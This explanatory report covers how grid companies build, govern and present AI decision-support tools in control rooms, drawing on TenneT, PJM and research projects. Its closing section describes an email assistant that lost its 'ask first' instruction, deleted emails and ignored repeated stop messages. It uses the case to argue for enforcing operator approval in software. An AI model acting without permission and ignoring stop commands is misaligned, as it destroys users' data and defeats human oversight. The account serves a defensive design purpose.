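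In a small company, one person may cover two or three of these fields. Training can also help colleagues understand each other. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia, opened an online "Analytics Academy" to all its staff in 2023. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 333 employees had spent nearly 4,000 hours on it. That is about 12 hours each, which is enough to help staff ask developers better questions but too little to qualify them to do a developer's job.

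### From choosing the problem to changing the tool

The table shows one workable way to assign decisions. The tool owner is a named person in the operations department with a budget and enough time for the job. Job titles vary, but the head of operations should make the first and last big decisions because that department has to deal with the results.

| Step | Who decides | Who must be consulted | Document handed on |
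|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the problem | Head of operations | Operators, engineers, developers | Problem statement: the decision to improve, the action that follows, the measure of success |
| Write requirements | Tool owner | All six disciplines | Requirements with a pass mark for each |
| Prepare data and simulator | Lead power-system engineer | Developers, operators, security | Data record: sources, known errors, constraints left out |
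| Design the interface | Tool owner, advised by human-factors specialist | Operators, developers | Screen specification and list of misreadings seen in trials |
| Release | Head of operations; security and compliance can block | Shift supervisors, developers, engineers | Release note: version, permitted uses, fallback, contact |
| Change after release | Tool owner; head of operations if the advice or its permitted uses change | Operators, developers, security | Change record with new test results |

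**Choosing the problem.** Two PJM projects show why the problem statement has to name the action that staff will take on the tool's results. After a trader's default caused large losses, PJM used anomaly detection to look for odd bids in its market for financial transmission rights, contracts that protect traders against congestion costs. The software could find unusual bids, but these were not necessarily harmful, and PJM had no procedure for what an analyst should do next. In the other project, anomalies in local electricity demand appeared on screen as a storm crossed the region. The anomalies were real but did not show how to respond, and PJM ended the project. Walter and colleagues advise managers to check at the start whether the company could act on the result.

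Guidance from ASD's ACSC includes a fictional problem statement that a grid company could copy, for a tool that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. The statement lists the people affected, the main risk (replacing equipment too early) and the measures of success, such as 25 per cent less downtime. ASD's ACSC also tells companies to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI.

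A company has to decide whether to build the tool, buy it or work with a partner. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) places this decision after a review of the company's data, money, skilled staff, objectives, risks and regulatory duties. A bought tool still needs an owner inside the company, because the supplier can repair the software but cannot decide how operators should use it.

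**Writing requirements.** Operators and developers can easily agree on a written requirement but understand it differently, and drawings help to expose this. Leyli-abadi and colleagues used ARCADIA, a systems-engineering method that describes a tool in several views. The operational view shows the people and systems around the tool, the functional view shows what it has to do, and the logical view shows which components do it. An operator can see that the operational view leaves out a telephone call without having to read any code. The tool owner should set the pass marks at this stage, before anyone has results to defend.

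A good model can be impractical if its data takes too much work to prepare. PJM's staff read outage requests to identify which ones would involve energising new equipment, and PJM tried to automate this task. One algorithm gave a good balance between false alarms and misses. However, each company wrote its requests differently, so the text needed different preparation for each. PJM judged the process too complex for daily use and left the task with staff.

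When several organisations pool their data, the legal and technical work may need different leaders. Monti, of the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Information Technology, describes a European initiative in which the research association CRESYM handles the organisational and legal side and the Fraunhofer Center Digital Energy leads the work on data.

**Designing the interface.** Operators who helped to design a screen already know what it means, so the human-factors specialist should also watch other operators use it for the first time. The developer needs to attend, because some misreadings come from the model's output and changing the layout won't fix them.

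A release note should state what the tool may be used for as well as which version is running. PJM researchers developed a method for choosing which customers to disconnect when several lines might overload together, as happened in a 2022 storm with 16 transmission outages. The method passed its tests, but in an internal discussion PJM staff suggested that operators would still have to verify each plan before sending it to the company that owns the lines. The release note should include that condition of use, along with the threshold at which the control room goes back to its older software. ASD's ACSC advises companies to set this threshold in advance.

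**Changes after release.** Models lose accuracy as conditions diverge from their training data. During the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020, PJM's weekday peak demand was on average 10.4 per cent lower than normal, so a forecasting model trained on earlier years would have relied on outdated patterns. Walter and colleagues say that it is hard to know when a gradual decline calls for action, and that alarms and dashboards help only if staff have time to respond. The tool owner therefore needs a numerical threshold for action and a named person to respond when it is reached. A supplier's update also counts as a change, even if the screen looks the same.

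### Turning "model confidence" into an operating rule

Suppose a tool forecasts at 15:30 that 780 MW will flow through the corridor of lines A, B and C at 18:00, and displays "confidence: 90 per cent". With all three lines in service, the corridor is secure up to 800 MW. An operator could easily conclude that the corridor has a 90 per cent chance of being secure that evening.

The developer, however, uses "90 per cent confidence" to mean that the actual flow was within 60 MW of the forecast in 180 of 200 earlier cases with similar weather. The likely range is therefore 720 to 840 MW, which includes the 800 MW limit. The power-system engineer asks how often the flow exceeded the forecast by more than 20 MW, which would take it past the limit. The developer counts 58 cases, so the chance that the corridor will be insecure is about 29 per cent. The operator could learn almost nothing about that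 risk from the 90 per cent figure.

Next, the team has to decide how much risk the operator can take without preparing. Developers cannot settle this from the data, because it means weighing unnecessary preparation against the danger of being unprepared. Suppose the head of operations accepts 1 case in 20. The flow exceeded the forecast by more than 60 MW in 10 of the 200 cases, or 1 in 20, so the operator should start preparing when the forecast is above 800 − 60 = 740 MW.

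The operators then add what they can do and by when, again allowing five minutes for switching and two hours for redispatch. The finished rule reads:

- The rule applies only when lines A, B and C are all in service.
- If the 15:30 forecast for 18:00 is above 740 MW, the operator checks before 16:00 whether staff can switch out line A that evening.
- If they cannot, the operator decides on redispatch by 16:00.
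- If they can, the operator looks at the 17:00 forecast and decides on switching by 17:55.
- If the forecast is missing or more than an hour old, the operator acts as if it were above 740 MW.

The rule no longer uses the word "confidence", which the operator does not need. Its drawback is that at a forecast of 780 MW, the preparation will prove unnecessary about seven times in ten. The team should tell operators this beforehand, or they may decide after a few quiet evenings that the tool's warnings are false alarms. The developer also has to repeat the count when a new wind farm connects, because the 200 old cases may no longer be a fair guide.

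Governance requirements need the same translation. The most detailed set written for grids is probably the Adaptive AI Governance Framework for the Electric Sector (AAIGF-E), which Suhail Ahmad Rana, an independent researcher, released as a preprint in April 2026. Its 111 controls, which are safeguards an auditor can check, cover 11 areas of risk. Rana's *AI governance and OT security for critical infrastructure* presents the framework as an addition to NERC's security standards and argues that no mandatory standard yet covers model drift or the influence of AI output on operators. Rana's *Research led AI governance for critical infrastructure* lists seven stages for the controls, from governance and design to response and recovery. Rana was still offering the framework for pilot assessments in mid-2026, so a company should use it as a checklist, not as proven practice.

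A control usually needs more than one wording. For a control on drift, compliance staff might write, "Monitor the model for loss of accuracy and define a threshold for intervention." An engineer on the corridor needs something more like, "Every Monday, compare the last 60 forecasts with the measured flows. If the flow was more than 60 MW above the forecast six times or more, suspend the 740 MW rule and tell the shift supervisor." Six is twice the number of such cases normally expected. The auditor can check the first version against a standard, and the engineer can carry out the second. Somebody who understands both has to confirm that they match.

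### Three teams

TenneT did much of the work on its tool in-house. It set up a programme called Control Room of the Future in summer 2020 and gave congestion management high priority. The author list of Viebahn, Kop and colleagues' *C2 - GridOptions Tool* (2024), a rough guide to who was involved, includes six people from TenneT, three from the French company Artelys and one from Delft University of Technology. Operators took part in developing the interface. Viebahn and colleagues report that the tool's switching plans were significantly better than the plans operators already knew. Leyli-abadi and colleagues call the tool the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a TSO's control room.

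Outside partners helped TenneT build the tool and also examine how operators used it. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a user study carried out with Linköping University and Fontys University of Applied Sciences. At Delft, Koster pointed out that information flowed only from the tool to the operator, and that research led to the three two-way patterns.

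In TU Delft's *Learning to Run a Power Network* (2023), a set of conference talks, Davide Barbieri of TenneT listed a "contrast between users and business case" among the issues with GridOptions. The slide does not elaborate, but one likely reason is that a business case is based on savings on redispatch, while an operator also cares whether a plan is simple and easy to understand. Barbieri also said that grid data was difficult to share. TenneT's answer was a platform that accepts different data formats, so that outside researchers can develop methods on open data and TenneT can test the same code on its own grid.

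AI4REALNET is much broader. It has a budget of just under €4 million, and its researchers include computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and engineers. At the start, representatives of RTE, TenneT, the German and Swiss railways and NAV Portugal described their work to the researchers in a joint workshop. Mussi and colleagues found that decisions in the three industries had much in common, including tight deadlines, conflicting aims and the need for several people to agree. These similarities support sharing software and research methods, but each company has to set its own pass marks because the consequences of a decision differ between industries.

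The project's official account, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, covers the year to September 2025. It lists a shared operator interface, three improved simulators, and an evaluation plan with 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios. It mentions no setbacks, as is common in reports to funders, so it is a poor guide to how well the disciplines cooperated. The number of indicators may reflect the breadth of the team, since each discipline defines success differently. A grid company that borrows these indicators would still have to decide which few could block a release.

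PNNL's human-factors group starts from the operator rather than a particular tool. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) introduces a team of five: a project manager, a security engineer, a professional trainer and two human-factors specialists. They work in a simulated control room, and operators from four utilities took part in their earlier training sessions. The team offers credit hours that count towards operators' NERC certification. Many projects overlook that a utility needs a reason to release people from a busy rota, and the credit hours provide one.

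The researchers had planned to measure situation awareness by having the trainer ask questions during the exercises. The sessions changed their view of what to study. They learned from the conversations that operators moved quickly from understanding the grid to planning what to do, and that situation awareness alone did not capture this thinking. One operator, for example, was already considering whether a line from a neighbouring company would help restore supply faster. The team also learned that operators who rotated between workstations found alarms harder to manage, and it suggested uniform terms and help files linked to each alarm. A developer working only from alarm logs would probably have missed this difficulty. PNNL says that involving human-factors staff early leads to better adoption, which is plausible, but the claim comes from the group's own brochure and is not supported by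 a comparison.

### How cooperation breaks down

**The team optimises a number that operators do not care about.** Research competitions make this easy. In the 2023 Delft edition of L2RPN, software agents controlled a test grid in five-minute steps and received a score of up to 100. The winners scored 58.98. Barbieri explained that TenneT also needed a plan for the whole day, few switching actions, a preference for switches that staff can operate remotely, and several options to choose from.

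Suppose plan X cuts the highest line loading from 104 to 88 per cent with nine switching actions, some of them by crews on site. Plan Y cuts it to 93 per cent with two remote switching actions. A model that scores only the loading will rank X first, but most operators would probably choose Y. A sign of this mismatch is that the test score keeps rising while operators keep passing over the top suggestion. A precaution that takes little effort is to ask several operators to rank a few dozen old plans before training starts, then check whether the metric ranks them in a similar order.

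Christian Merz of Elia Group told the same Delft session that the competition software was a good way to demonstrate reinforcement learning to the business but difficult to adapt to the company's own grids. This was because the data was inconsistent and the power-flow calculations were too slow for a grid of that size. TenneT also had to deal with a grid model that changes constantly.

Some omissions from a simulator are small enough to escape notice, such as the pause that some equipment needs between operations. If the simulator allows immediate switching, the model may learn to open and close the same switch every few minutes. Optimisation makes such gaps worse, because a search through thousands of plans tends to find those whose drawbacks the simulator leaves out. Operators will then repeatedly reject proposals for the same reason. The engineer should add that reason to the data record,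 and the developer should fix the simulator before anyone works further on the model.

When operators join the project only at the end, the team has already settled the problem, the data and the metric, so operators can influence little except the colours and labels. If they comment only on the screen, the team probably asked them too late. After release, another sign of this may be that operators open the tool only during audits.

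Choosing one enthusiastic operator at the start is not enough, because after two years on the project that person knows the tool far better than anyone on shift and may no longer notice what is confusing. The tool owner should keep one experienced operator on the team for continuity and bring in others for each trial, including sceptics and people from the night shift. The operators' managers need to put those hours on the rota, since operators cannot leave the desk whenever a developer has a question.

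**Nobody owns the tool after the project.** PJM started a machine-learning team in 2019 with volunteers from across the company. They were keen, but their regular jobs came first and their managers did not evaluate them on the team's work. Projects dragged on for years, and volunteers who left were hard to replace. The team built a model to forecast net interchange, the balance of power that PJM exchanges with its neighbours. The model performed exceptionally well for some of the connections, and PJM planned to put it into service, but had to end the project because it had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model.

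AI4REALNET faces the same risk on a larger scale, because its funding ends in March 2027. In early 2026 its coordinator asked LF Energy, which hosts open-source software for the energy industry, to take on the main components. Bessa said in *AINETUS* that the partners wanted to continue the work and might seek more European funding. The documentation still needed work, and the team planned to integrate the components at RTE in April 2026. An open-source host can preserve the code and attract contributors, but it has no duty to respond when a forecast fails in a control room.

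A grid company that uses an AI tool in its control room needs an owner for the tool and a deputy, both from its own staff and with time set aside for the work. They should be able to retrain or withdraw the model, and to call on the developers under a contract for repairs they cannot do themselves. Neglect is easy to spot in the records. For example, the last retraining may predate a major change to the grid, or the contact in the release note may have left the company a year ago. If nobody in the company will accept the job of owner, the head of operations should refuse the release, even if the tool passed every test.

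## Designing the advice the operator sees

A tool with a good model and a committed owner can still lead operators into mistakes, because people respond differently to the same calculation depending on how it is presented. A grid company can show the operator one plan to accept or reject, or several plans with the evidence for and against each. It can also let the operator add constraints and ask for another search. These options differ in how long they take and in the mistakes they tend to cause.

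### One plan, several plans or a dialogue

Suppose 900 MW is again flowing through the corridor of lines A, B and C, so that the loss of B or C would overload A. A tool that gives only one recommendation displays "Switch out line A". The operator can read this in a second and approve it almost as fast if it looks reasonable. But if the operator has doubts, the tool gives no help with the alternatives.

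A tool that shows several options also lists moving 100 MW of generation south, and compares its cost with the redundancy lost by switching out A. Tim Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Queensland, calls this approach "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The software filters out unlikely options and gives evidence for and against any the user wants to examine, without necessarily recommending one. Miller argues that explaining a recommendation only justifies one answer, whereas good decision-makers look for evidence against their own. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that he cites, the best performers formed an early view and then tried to disprove it. Trainees who stuck to their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better.

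In a dialogue, the operator can add what the tool doesn't know. Suppose line B goes out for repair at 14:00. The operator enters this and asks for another search. With only A and C left, either line must be able to carry the whole flow if the other fails, so the flow must fall to A's limit of 400 MW. This requires moving 500 MW of generation, and neither of the earlier remedies would have been enough.

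Experiments on the first two forms have produced conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people recruited online to judge whether 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The model got half of the houses wrong. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence for it, and followed that answer in 74 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. The other group saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no answer, and chose the model's wrong price in 53 per cent of those cases. When the model was right, the second group chose a different price in 24 per cent of cases, compared with 18 per cent for the first group. Both groups took about 18 minutes.

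Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit among 375 people who estimated whether strangers earned more than the median income. Participants who could call up evidence for and against took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those who saw only a recommendation, and were no more accurate. This is probably in part because Kornowicz put the evidence behind buttons, and only 63 per cent of participants opened both sides every time. Le and colleagues showed the evidence from the start, which is the safer design for a control room. Both experiments tested laypeople on small tasks, so they are better evidence of the kinds of mistake operators might make than of how often they would make them.

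The value of showing several options also depends on how often the tool is wrong. In the house-price experiment, showing several options prevented about 21 wrong acceptances per 100 wrong answers and added about 7 wrong rejections per 100 right ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, it helps overall only when the tool is wrong more than about 24 per cent of the time. On a grid, accepting a bad plan usually does far more harm than rejecting a good one. If it does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent. This assumes that people would check a more accurate tool just as carefully, which is doubtful.

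| Form | Time | How operators may rely on it too much | How they may rely on it too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Shortest | They agree without considering an alternative | They dislike the one plan and stop consulting the tool |
| Several options with evidence | Grows with the number of options | They assume the list is complete, or believe persuasive but wrong evidence | They face too many unfamiliar plans and return to one they know |
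| Dialogue | Another search and review in each round | They steer the search towards a favourite plan and treat the result as confirmation | They lose patience after a few rounds and study the problem by hand |

A ranked list is a compromise for real-time use. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes an assistant that produces one in under three seconds on a simulated grid. The operator tests the candidates in a power-flow simulation and confirms one. The top-ranked plan still works much like a single recommendation, especially when the operator has time to test only one.

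### Comparing plans that are good at different things

A list of options is useful only if the options differ in ways that operators care about. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, compare day-ahead switching plans on four objectives that TenneT identified while developing GridOptions. A plan specifies the grid's layout for each of the 24 hours. In the reference layout, every busbar coupler (the switch that joins two busbars in a substation) is closed. Lower is better on all four objectives:

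| Objective | What it measures | Calculation for a plan with layout g(t) in hour t |
|---|---|---|
| Worst N-1 loading | The highest loading of any line or transformer after any single contingency, as a percentage of its limit | Maximum over all hours of the worst loading in g(t) |
| Topological depth | How far the plan splits the grid at its most complicated | Maximum over all hours of the number of open couplers in g(t) |
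| Switching actions | How often the layout changes | Number of hours after the first in which g(t) differs from g(t−1) |
| Time away from the reference layout | How long operators work with an unusual grid | Number of hours in which g(t) is not the reference layout |

The switching count is a crude measure because it treats a change that moves one switch the same as one that moves ten, and it leaves out the work of getting into the day's opening layout. TenneT also wants to minimise the number of busbar operations, but Groeneveld and colleagues' exact method cannot yet include this goal.

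The following three plans are invented. Each keeps the grid within its limits on a day with morning and evening congestion.

| Plan | Worst N-1 loading | Depth | Switching actions | Hours away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long split: open one coupler from 07:00 to 21:00 | 97% | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Double split: open two couplers from 07:00 to 21:00 | 84% | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| Short splits: open one coupler from 07:00 to 10:00 and from 17:00 to 21:00 | 99% | 1 | 4 | 7 |

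No plan is best on all four objectives. The double split leaves the most margin but divides the grid in two places. The short splits return the grid to its familiar layout for most of the day but need twice as many changes. A fourth plan that opened the long split's coupler from 06:00 to 22:00, with the same worst loading, would be worse than the long split on one objective and better on none, so the tool should drop it. The plans that remain after this test form the Pareto front.

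Operators can choose among the remaining options by considering what might go wrong. If loading rises in proportion to the flow, the short splits reach a limit when flows are 1 per cent above forecast, the long split at 3 per cent and the double split at 19 per cent. On a day with uncertain wind, that larger margin could be reason enough to choose the double split, but the operator may have to rule it out if a repair crew is working at the second substation.

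To recommend only one of these plans, the software has to combine the objectives into a single score. Suppose it adds one point for each percentage point of loading, plus penalties for the other three objectives. The lowest total wins:

| Penalty per open coupler / switching action / hour away | Long split | Double split | Short splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 3 / 1 | 122 | **114** | 123 |
| 15 / 3 / 1 | **132** | 134 | 133 |
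| 5 / 3 / 3 | 150 | 142 | **137** |

Each set of penalties ranks a different plan first. A developer may have chosen the penalties months earlier, and an operator who sees only the top-ranked plan cannot tell how closely the others scored.

Real cases are much larger. Groeneveld and colleagues studied one heavily congested day on part of TenneT's grid, with about 252,000 possible layouts. In the reference layout, the worst N-1 loading reached 144 per cent. Their exact method found 83 Pareto-optimal trade-offs, which almost 164 million plans could achieve. The method took less than three minutes, not counting the lengthy flow calculations beforehand. Every plan that kept N-1 loading below 100 per cent stayed out of the reference layout all day. The lowest loading, about 80 per cent, required five switching actions and a depth of three.

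The researchers also ran an evolutionary algorithm, the type of search that Elia Group's optimiser uses. Its best version found 9 of the 83 trade-offs, and no version found a plan below 100 per cent, although some such plans needed only one switching action. An operator who saw these results could reasonably conclude that switching couldn't solve the problem, and order redispatch instead. Developers who use a heuristic search should therefore test it against an exact search on past days, where feasible. The result comes from a single day, a simplified DC calculation and a forecast that the researchers treated as certain, so it doesn't show how often a heuristic search would miss such plans.

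### How TenneT's GridOptions works

An operator can't compare 83 trade-offs, let alone millions of plans. GridOptions narrows them down, and Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how. The first version covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations, where many solar parks want to connect. Operators use it in the evening to prepare for the next day, so they can wait up to an hour for an answer. The inputs are TenneT's working grid model, the forecasts of generation and demand, and the limits of the equipment. The search has five steps:

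1. **Calculate the flows.** The tool uses the DC approximation to compute flows for every permitted layout at every time step, with and without contingencies. It allows at most three open couplers. It also excludes layouts that leave fewer than two lines or transformers on a busbar, or in which one contingency would cut off part of the grid.
2. **Keep layouts that last.** The tool selects the layout that stays within limits for longest. It then finds the time step with the fewest selected layouts, picks the longest-lasting one available there, and repeats. The developers named this step after the game Tetris.
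3. **Build plans for the whole day.** Each change from one time step to the next has a cost, which combines loading, switching effort and the number of open couplers. A shortest-path algorithm, like those in route planners, finds the cheapest sequence. The tool repeats this with many random weightings, for the same reason that the three sets of penalties above each produced a different winner. It also adds plans that keep one layout all day.
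4. **Choose a varied selection.** The tool groups plans by the substations they use. From each group, it takes the best plan on each objective, the best on average and a few that change the layout least often. There are usually four or five groups, which gives 20 to 30 plans.
5. **Check the selection.** A full AC calculation tests these plans in the same commercial simulator that TenneT uses for its operations.

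The grouping in step 4 keeps the operator from getting a list of nearly identical plans. If all 20 plans used the same substation, a crew working there could make every one unusable.

The main screen is a table of plans. For each plan and time step, it shows the highest loading in normal operation, the highest after a contingency, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. The table also includes the default plan, with all couplers closed.

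Operators prefer the default plan if it is secure. If it shows red, they can sort and filter the alternatives and open one that looks promising. They can then read the detailed contingency results for a given hour and see which switches would change, in drawings that match those in the energy management system. The screen also marks equipment that they cannot switch remotely. They then choose a plan, taking into account anything learned since the calculation, and arrange the switching.

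TenneT first deployed GridOptions with a fixed shortlist of plans. The full search took too long to run every day, and a new set of plans each evening would have overloaded the operators, who have to understand an unfamiliar plan before they can use it. Each day, the tool recalculated the flows for the shortlisted plans, while developers ran the wider search on past days. They planned to update the list about once a month, after going through new plans with the operators. A fixed list may lack the best plan for an unusual day, but operators can learn its plans properly. Viebahn and colleagues report that even simple plans often reduced the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 per cent.

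Other companies face the same design choices. NESO, which operates Great Britain's electricity system, found topology optimisers partly developed and in operation at 13 transmission system operators in Europe, Asia and the United States.

### Editing a plan and searching again

Because GridOptions takes no feedback, an operator who likes a plan except for one substation has to pick another plan or study a variation by hand. *Feedback-Driven Topology Optimization in Transmission Grids* (Gardner, Preuschoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype, built at RWTH Aachen University, that lets the operator change the plan and run the optimiser again.

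They list 14 constraints on a switching plan and note that optimisers like theirs can directly handle only four: current and voltage limits on the TSO's own grid, the same limits on neighbouring grids, keeping the grid connected, and planned outages. The other ten include short-circuit currents, staff availability, wear on switches, the order of switching and the effect on plans for restoring the grid after a blackout. An operator who knows about these can accept a switching action, edit it, forbid it or add another. For each hour, the operator can fix the layout, limit the optimiser to a few choices or let it consider all of them. The software reuses earlier calculations and repeats the slowest ones only for layouts the operator has edited.

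Gardner and colleagues tested the prototype on a 12-hour period in a 120-node grid modelled on Germany's expected transmission grid in 2037. The optimiser's first plan contained 76 switching actions, partly because it kept alternating between two layouts from the sixth hour onwards. When the researchers used each layout alone for those hours, the optimiser's total score, which is mostly cost, worsened by at most 0.5 per cent. They kept the better layout and extended it back to the fifth hour. They also extended another layout over the first three hours and changed one substation in it to match the rest of the plan. The final plan needed 10 switching actions, and its score was 0.2 per cent worse than the original's.

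The edited layout was not among the optimiser's choices, so its first search could not have found the final plan, however many options it listed. However, the researchers made the edits themselves and did not report how long a working operator would need. The prototype also can't yet show the flows in the worst contingency next to the substation the operator is editing.

Operators shouldn't have to enter the same objection every evening. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026) showed layouts to operators, asked which ones they wouldn't use and why, and turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser. A company that does this should record the reason and date of each constraint. Otherwise, an objection that applied only during three weeks of construction work could keep ruling out good layouts for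 years.

When there is no time for several rounds, operators can express a preference through a single setting. The assistant that Fuxjäger and colleagues built has a slider for the balance between switching and redispatch. They tested it on 246 simulated days with congestion. At the midpoint, its plans used about 20 per cent as much redispatch as redispatch-only plans and 57 per cent as much switching as switching-only plans, and left less congestion than either. The scale was very uneven, though. A quarter of the way from redispatch to switching, redispatch had fallen by only 4 per cent. Operators therefore need to see the resulting plans, because they can tell little about them from the slider's position.

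### Showing when the model is unsure

A tool can present its advice well even in a situation it can't handle. The best-known attempt to make agents warn operators when this happens is the 2021 L2RPN competition, described in *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021). About 100 participants entered agents that had to run part of a test grid through 24 simulated weeks, in five-minute steps, while an automated opponent disconnected lines. An agent could send an alarm when its confidence in its own actions was low, and identify one of three areas as the source of trouble.

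The organisers represented the operator's attention as a budget of at most 3 points. Each alarm used 1 point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day. An agent could therefore send three alarms in quick succession, but then had to wait about 16 hours before sending another. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a failure, and any alarm between 10 and 60 minutes before it earned some credit. A later alarm would leave the operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague. Naming the wrong area reduced the score by a third, and a failure without a valid alarm lost the agent 200 points. Alarms made up 30 per cent of the final score, and operating costs made up the rest.

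The two best agents each completed 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. The winner sent about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 while it kept the grid running. An operator would have received about 16 alarms for each failure it flagged in time, although some of the other alarms may have been about problems that the agent then resolved.

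Marot and colleagues also tried simple alarm rules. One sent an alarm when a line was out of service and another was overloaded. It gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 scenarios when combined with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 with a more capable agent, because it used its alarm budget on overloads that the agent could fix. Adding a check of what would happen if another line failed raised these counts to 21 and 13, respectively. A tool's warning should therefore depend on whether the tool can solve the problem, since the operator already has alarms for overloads.

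No operators took part in the competition, and a budget that recovers at a fixed rate is a crude model of a tired operator on a night shift. Later competitions added other aims. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) groups the 2022 and 2023 editions under future energy and carbon neutrality. In a white paper on the 2023 edition, Artelys (2024) lists limiting the carbon emissions of remedial actions as a key objective. That edition kept the idea of a warning, and its scoring software (RTE, 2023) includes an "alert" component.

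Testing the advice against wrong forecasts can also reveal uncertainty. Fuxjäger and colleagues made switching plans for one forecast, then tested them with all wind generation 10 per cent higher or lower, or with wind generation 25 per cent higher in the east and 25 per cent lower in the west, or the reverse. More than three quarters of the switching actions still reduced congestion, but a small share made it much worse than doing nothing, with potentially disastrous overloads. An average would hide those cases, so the screen should show each plan's worst result and the forecast that caused it.

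A warning is most useful when it shows the operator what to watch. For the plan to switch out line A, the warning could read, "This plan works up to 1,000 MW. Above that, losing B would overload C." The operator can then compare the measured flow with the 1,000 MW limit all evening.

### Explanations that operators can check

The evidence that explanations reduce blind trust or unjustified distrust is poor. Miller's review found that most people pay little attention to them, and that even explanations with no useful content can make people overconfident. Le and colleagues also tested a version that showed the evidence for the model's answer but hid the answer. People followed fewer wrong answers than when they saw the recommendation, but they rejected 41 per cent of the correct ones, compared with 18 per cent. Many found it hard to tell what the evidence was supposed to support. In Kornowicz's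 experiment, people who received both a recommendation and the evidence took 57 seconds per estimate and were no more accurate than those who received only the recommendation.

Grid companies can test a reason directly with a power-flow simulation, an advantage the designers of these experiments lacked. A good explanation would therefore give the operator figures to check, such as "If B fails now, A will carry 450 MW against a limit of 400. With A switched out, C will carry 900 MW against a limit of 1,000." An explanation such as "Wind forecast: 62 per cent of the decision" describes the model and gives the operator nothing to check. Gardner and colleagues recommend showing the flows before any action, after the switching alone, and after the switching and redispatch together, so that the operator can see whether the switching helps or the redispatch alone solves the problem.

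A simulation that runs on the same wrong data as the recommendation will support the same mistake. In a smaller follow-up to the house-price experiment, the evidence for one house pointed clearly to the wrong price, and everyone who saw the evidence for all three prices chose that price. The explanation should include the plan's assumptions, such as "Assumes B and C are in service". An operator who has just spoken to the repair crew at line C can then see the error without running a study.

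*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that evaluative AI requires more thought from decision-makers, who may prefer a simple recommendation. A sensible screen therefore shows the main reason for each plan and the main objection to it in one line, with the full contingency results a click away.

### Old data and too many alarms

Advice can be out of date by the time it appears. According to LF Energy (2026), TenneT's calculations for the European intraday security process took longer than the required time resolution and could not keep up with the data. TenneT has since deployed ReFlow, a platform that runs standard security processes at least ten times faster, according to DataCentreNews UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026).

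Speed reduces the problem, but the operator still needs to know how old the data is. Suppose a tool takes a snapshot of the grid at 14:00 and finishes its search at 14:15, and the operator reads the result at 14:25. The label "Updated 14:15" would make the data look 10 minutes old when it is 25 minutes old. The screen should give the time of the snapshot and the time of the forecast, which may be hours older. It should also withdraw a plan, or mark it clearly, if a relevant switch has moved since the snapshot. Each type of advice needs its own age limit, because a plan for tomorrow can use older data than one the operator has to carry out in five minutes.

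Every new tool also competes for operators' attention with the alarms they already receive. Marot and colleagues argued in their 2020 proposal for an assistant that control rooms could not go on adding applications and screens. They wanted a single interface that organises information by task and shows the operator only what each task requires. Viebahn and colleagues likewise want GridOptions to become part of a shared operator display, because separate tools can overload operators and weaken their situation awareness.

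Tidier alarms may provide some of the benefit that a company hopes to get from an AI assistant. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) compared four groups, with 92 participants in total, in a simulated process-plant control room. The groups had different levels of support, including alarm rationalisation (removing or ranking alarms that need no immediate response), on-screen procedures and an AI assistant. A grid company should likewise test its assistant against a control room with well-organised alarms. Otherwise, it may credit the assistant with an improvement that a few weeks of cleaning up the alarm list would have achieved.

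## Enforcing the operator's approval in software

GridOptions and similar optimisers can only display a plan, so nothing happens until an operator acts on it through another system. But developers can connect a language-model assistant directly to other software, and it could then start a simulation, send a notification or, if given access, open a switch. The grid company therefore has to ensure that the assistant can't act before the operator has agreed.

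### Why "ask first" is not enough

To use a tool, a language model writes a request that names the tool and fills in its inputs, called arguments. An ordinary program reads the request and runs the tool. The simplest way to keep a person in the loop is to add an instruction such as "Ask the operator before you change anything" to the text the model receives.

The model usually follows such an instruction, but when it doesn't, nothing stops the program from running the tool. The model may misjudge what counts as a change, give more weight to something later in the conversation, or no longer have the instruction in its context.

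*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, ran into this last problem with an email assistant. Yue had told the assistant to suggest which emails to delete and then wait for permission. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. The assistant started deleting emails and ignored several messages telling it to stop, so Yue had to run to the computer.

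This is one person's account of one product, but the same thing could happen in a control room. An assistant might pass every test on alarms from a quiet afternoon, then lose its instruction in the flood of alarms during a storm, when a wrong action could do the most damage.

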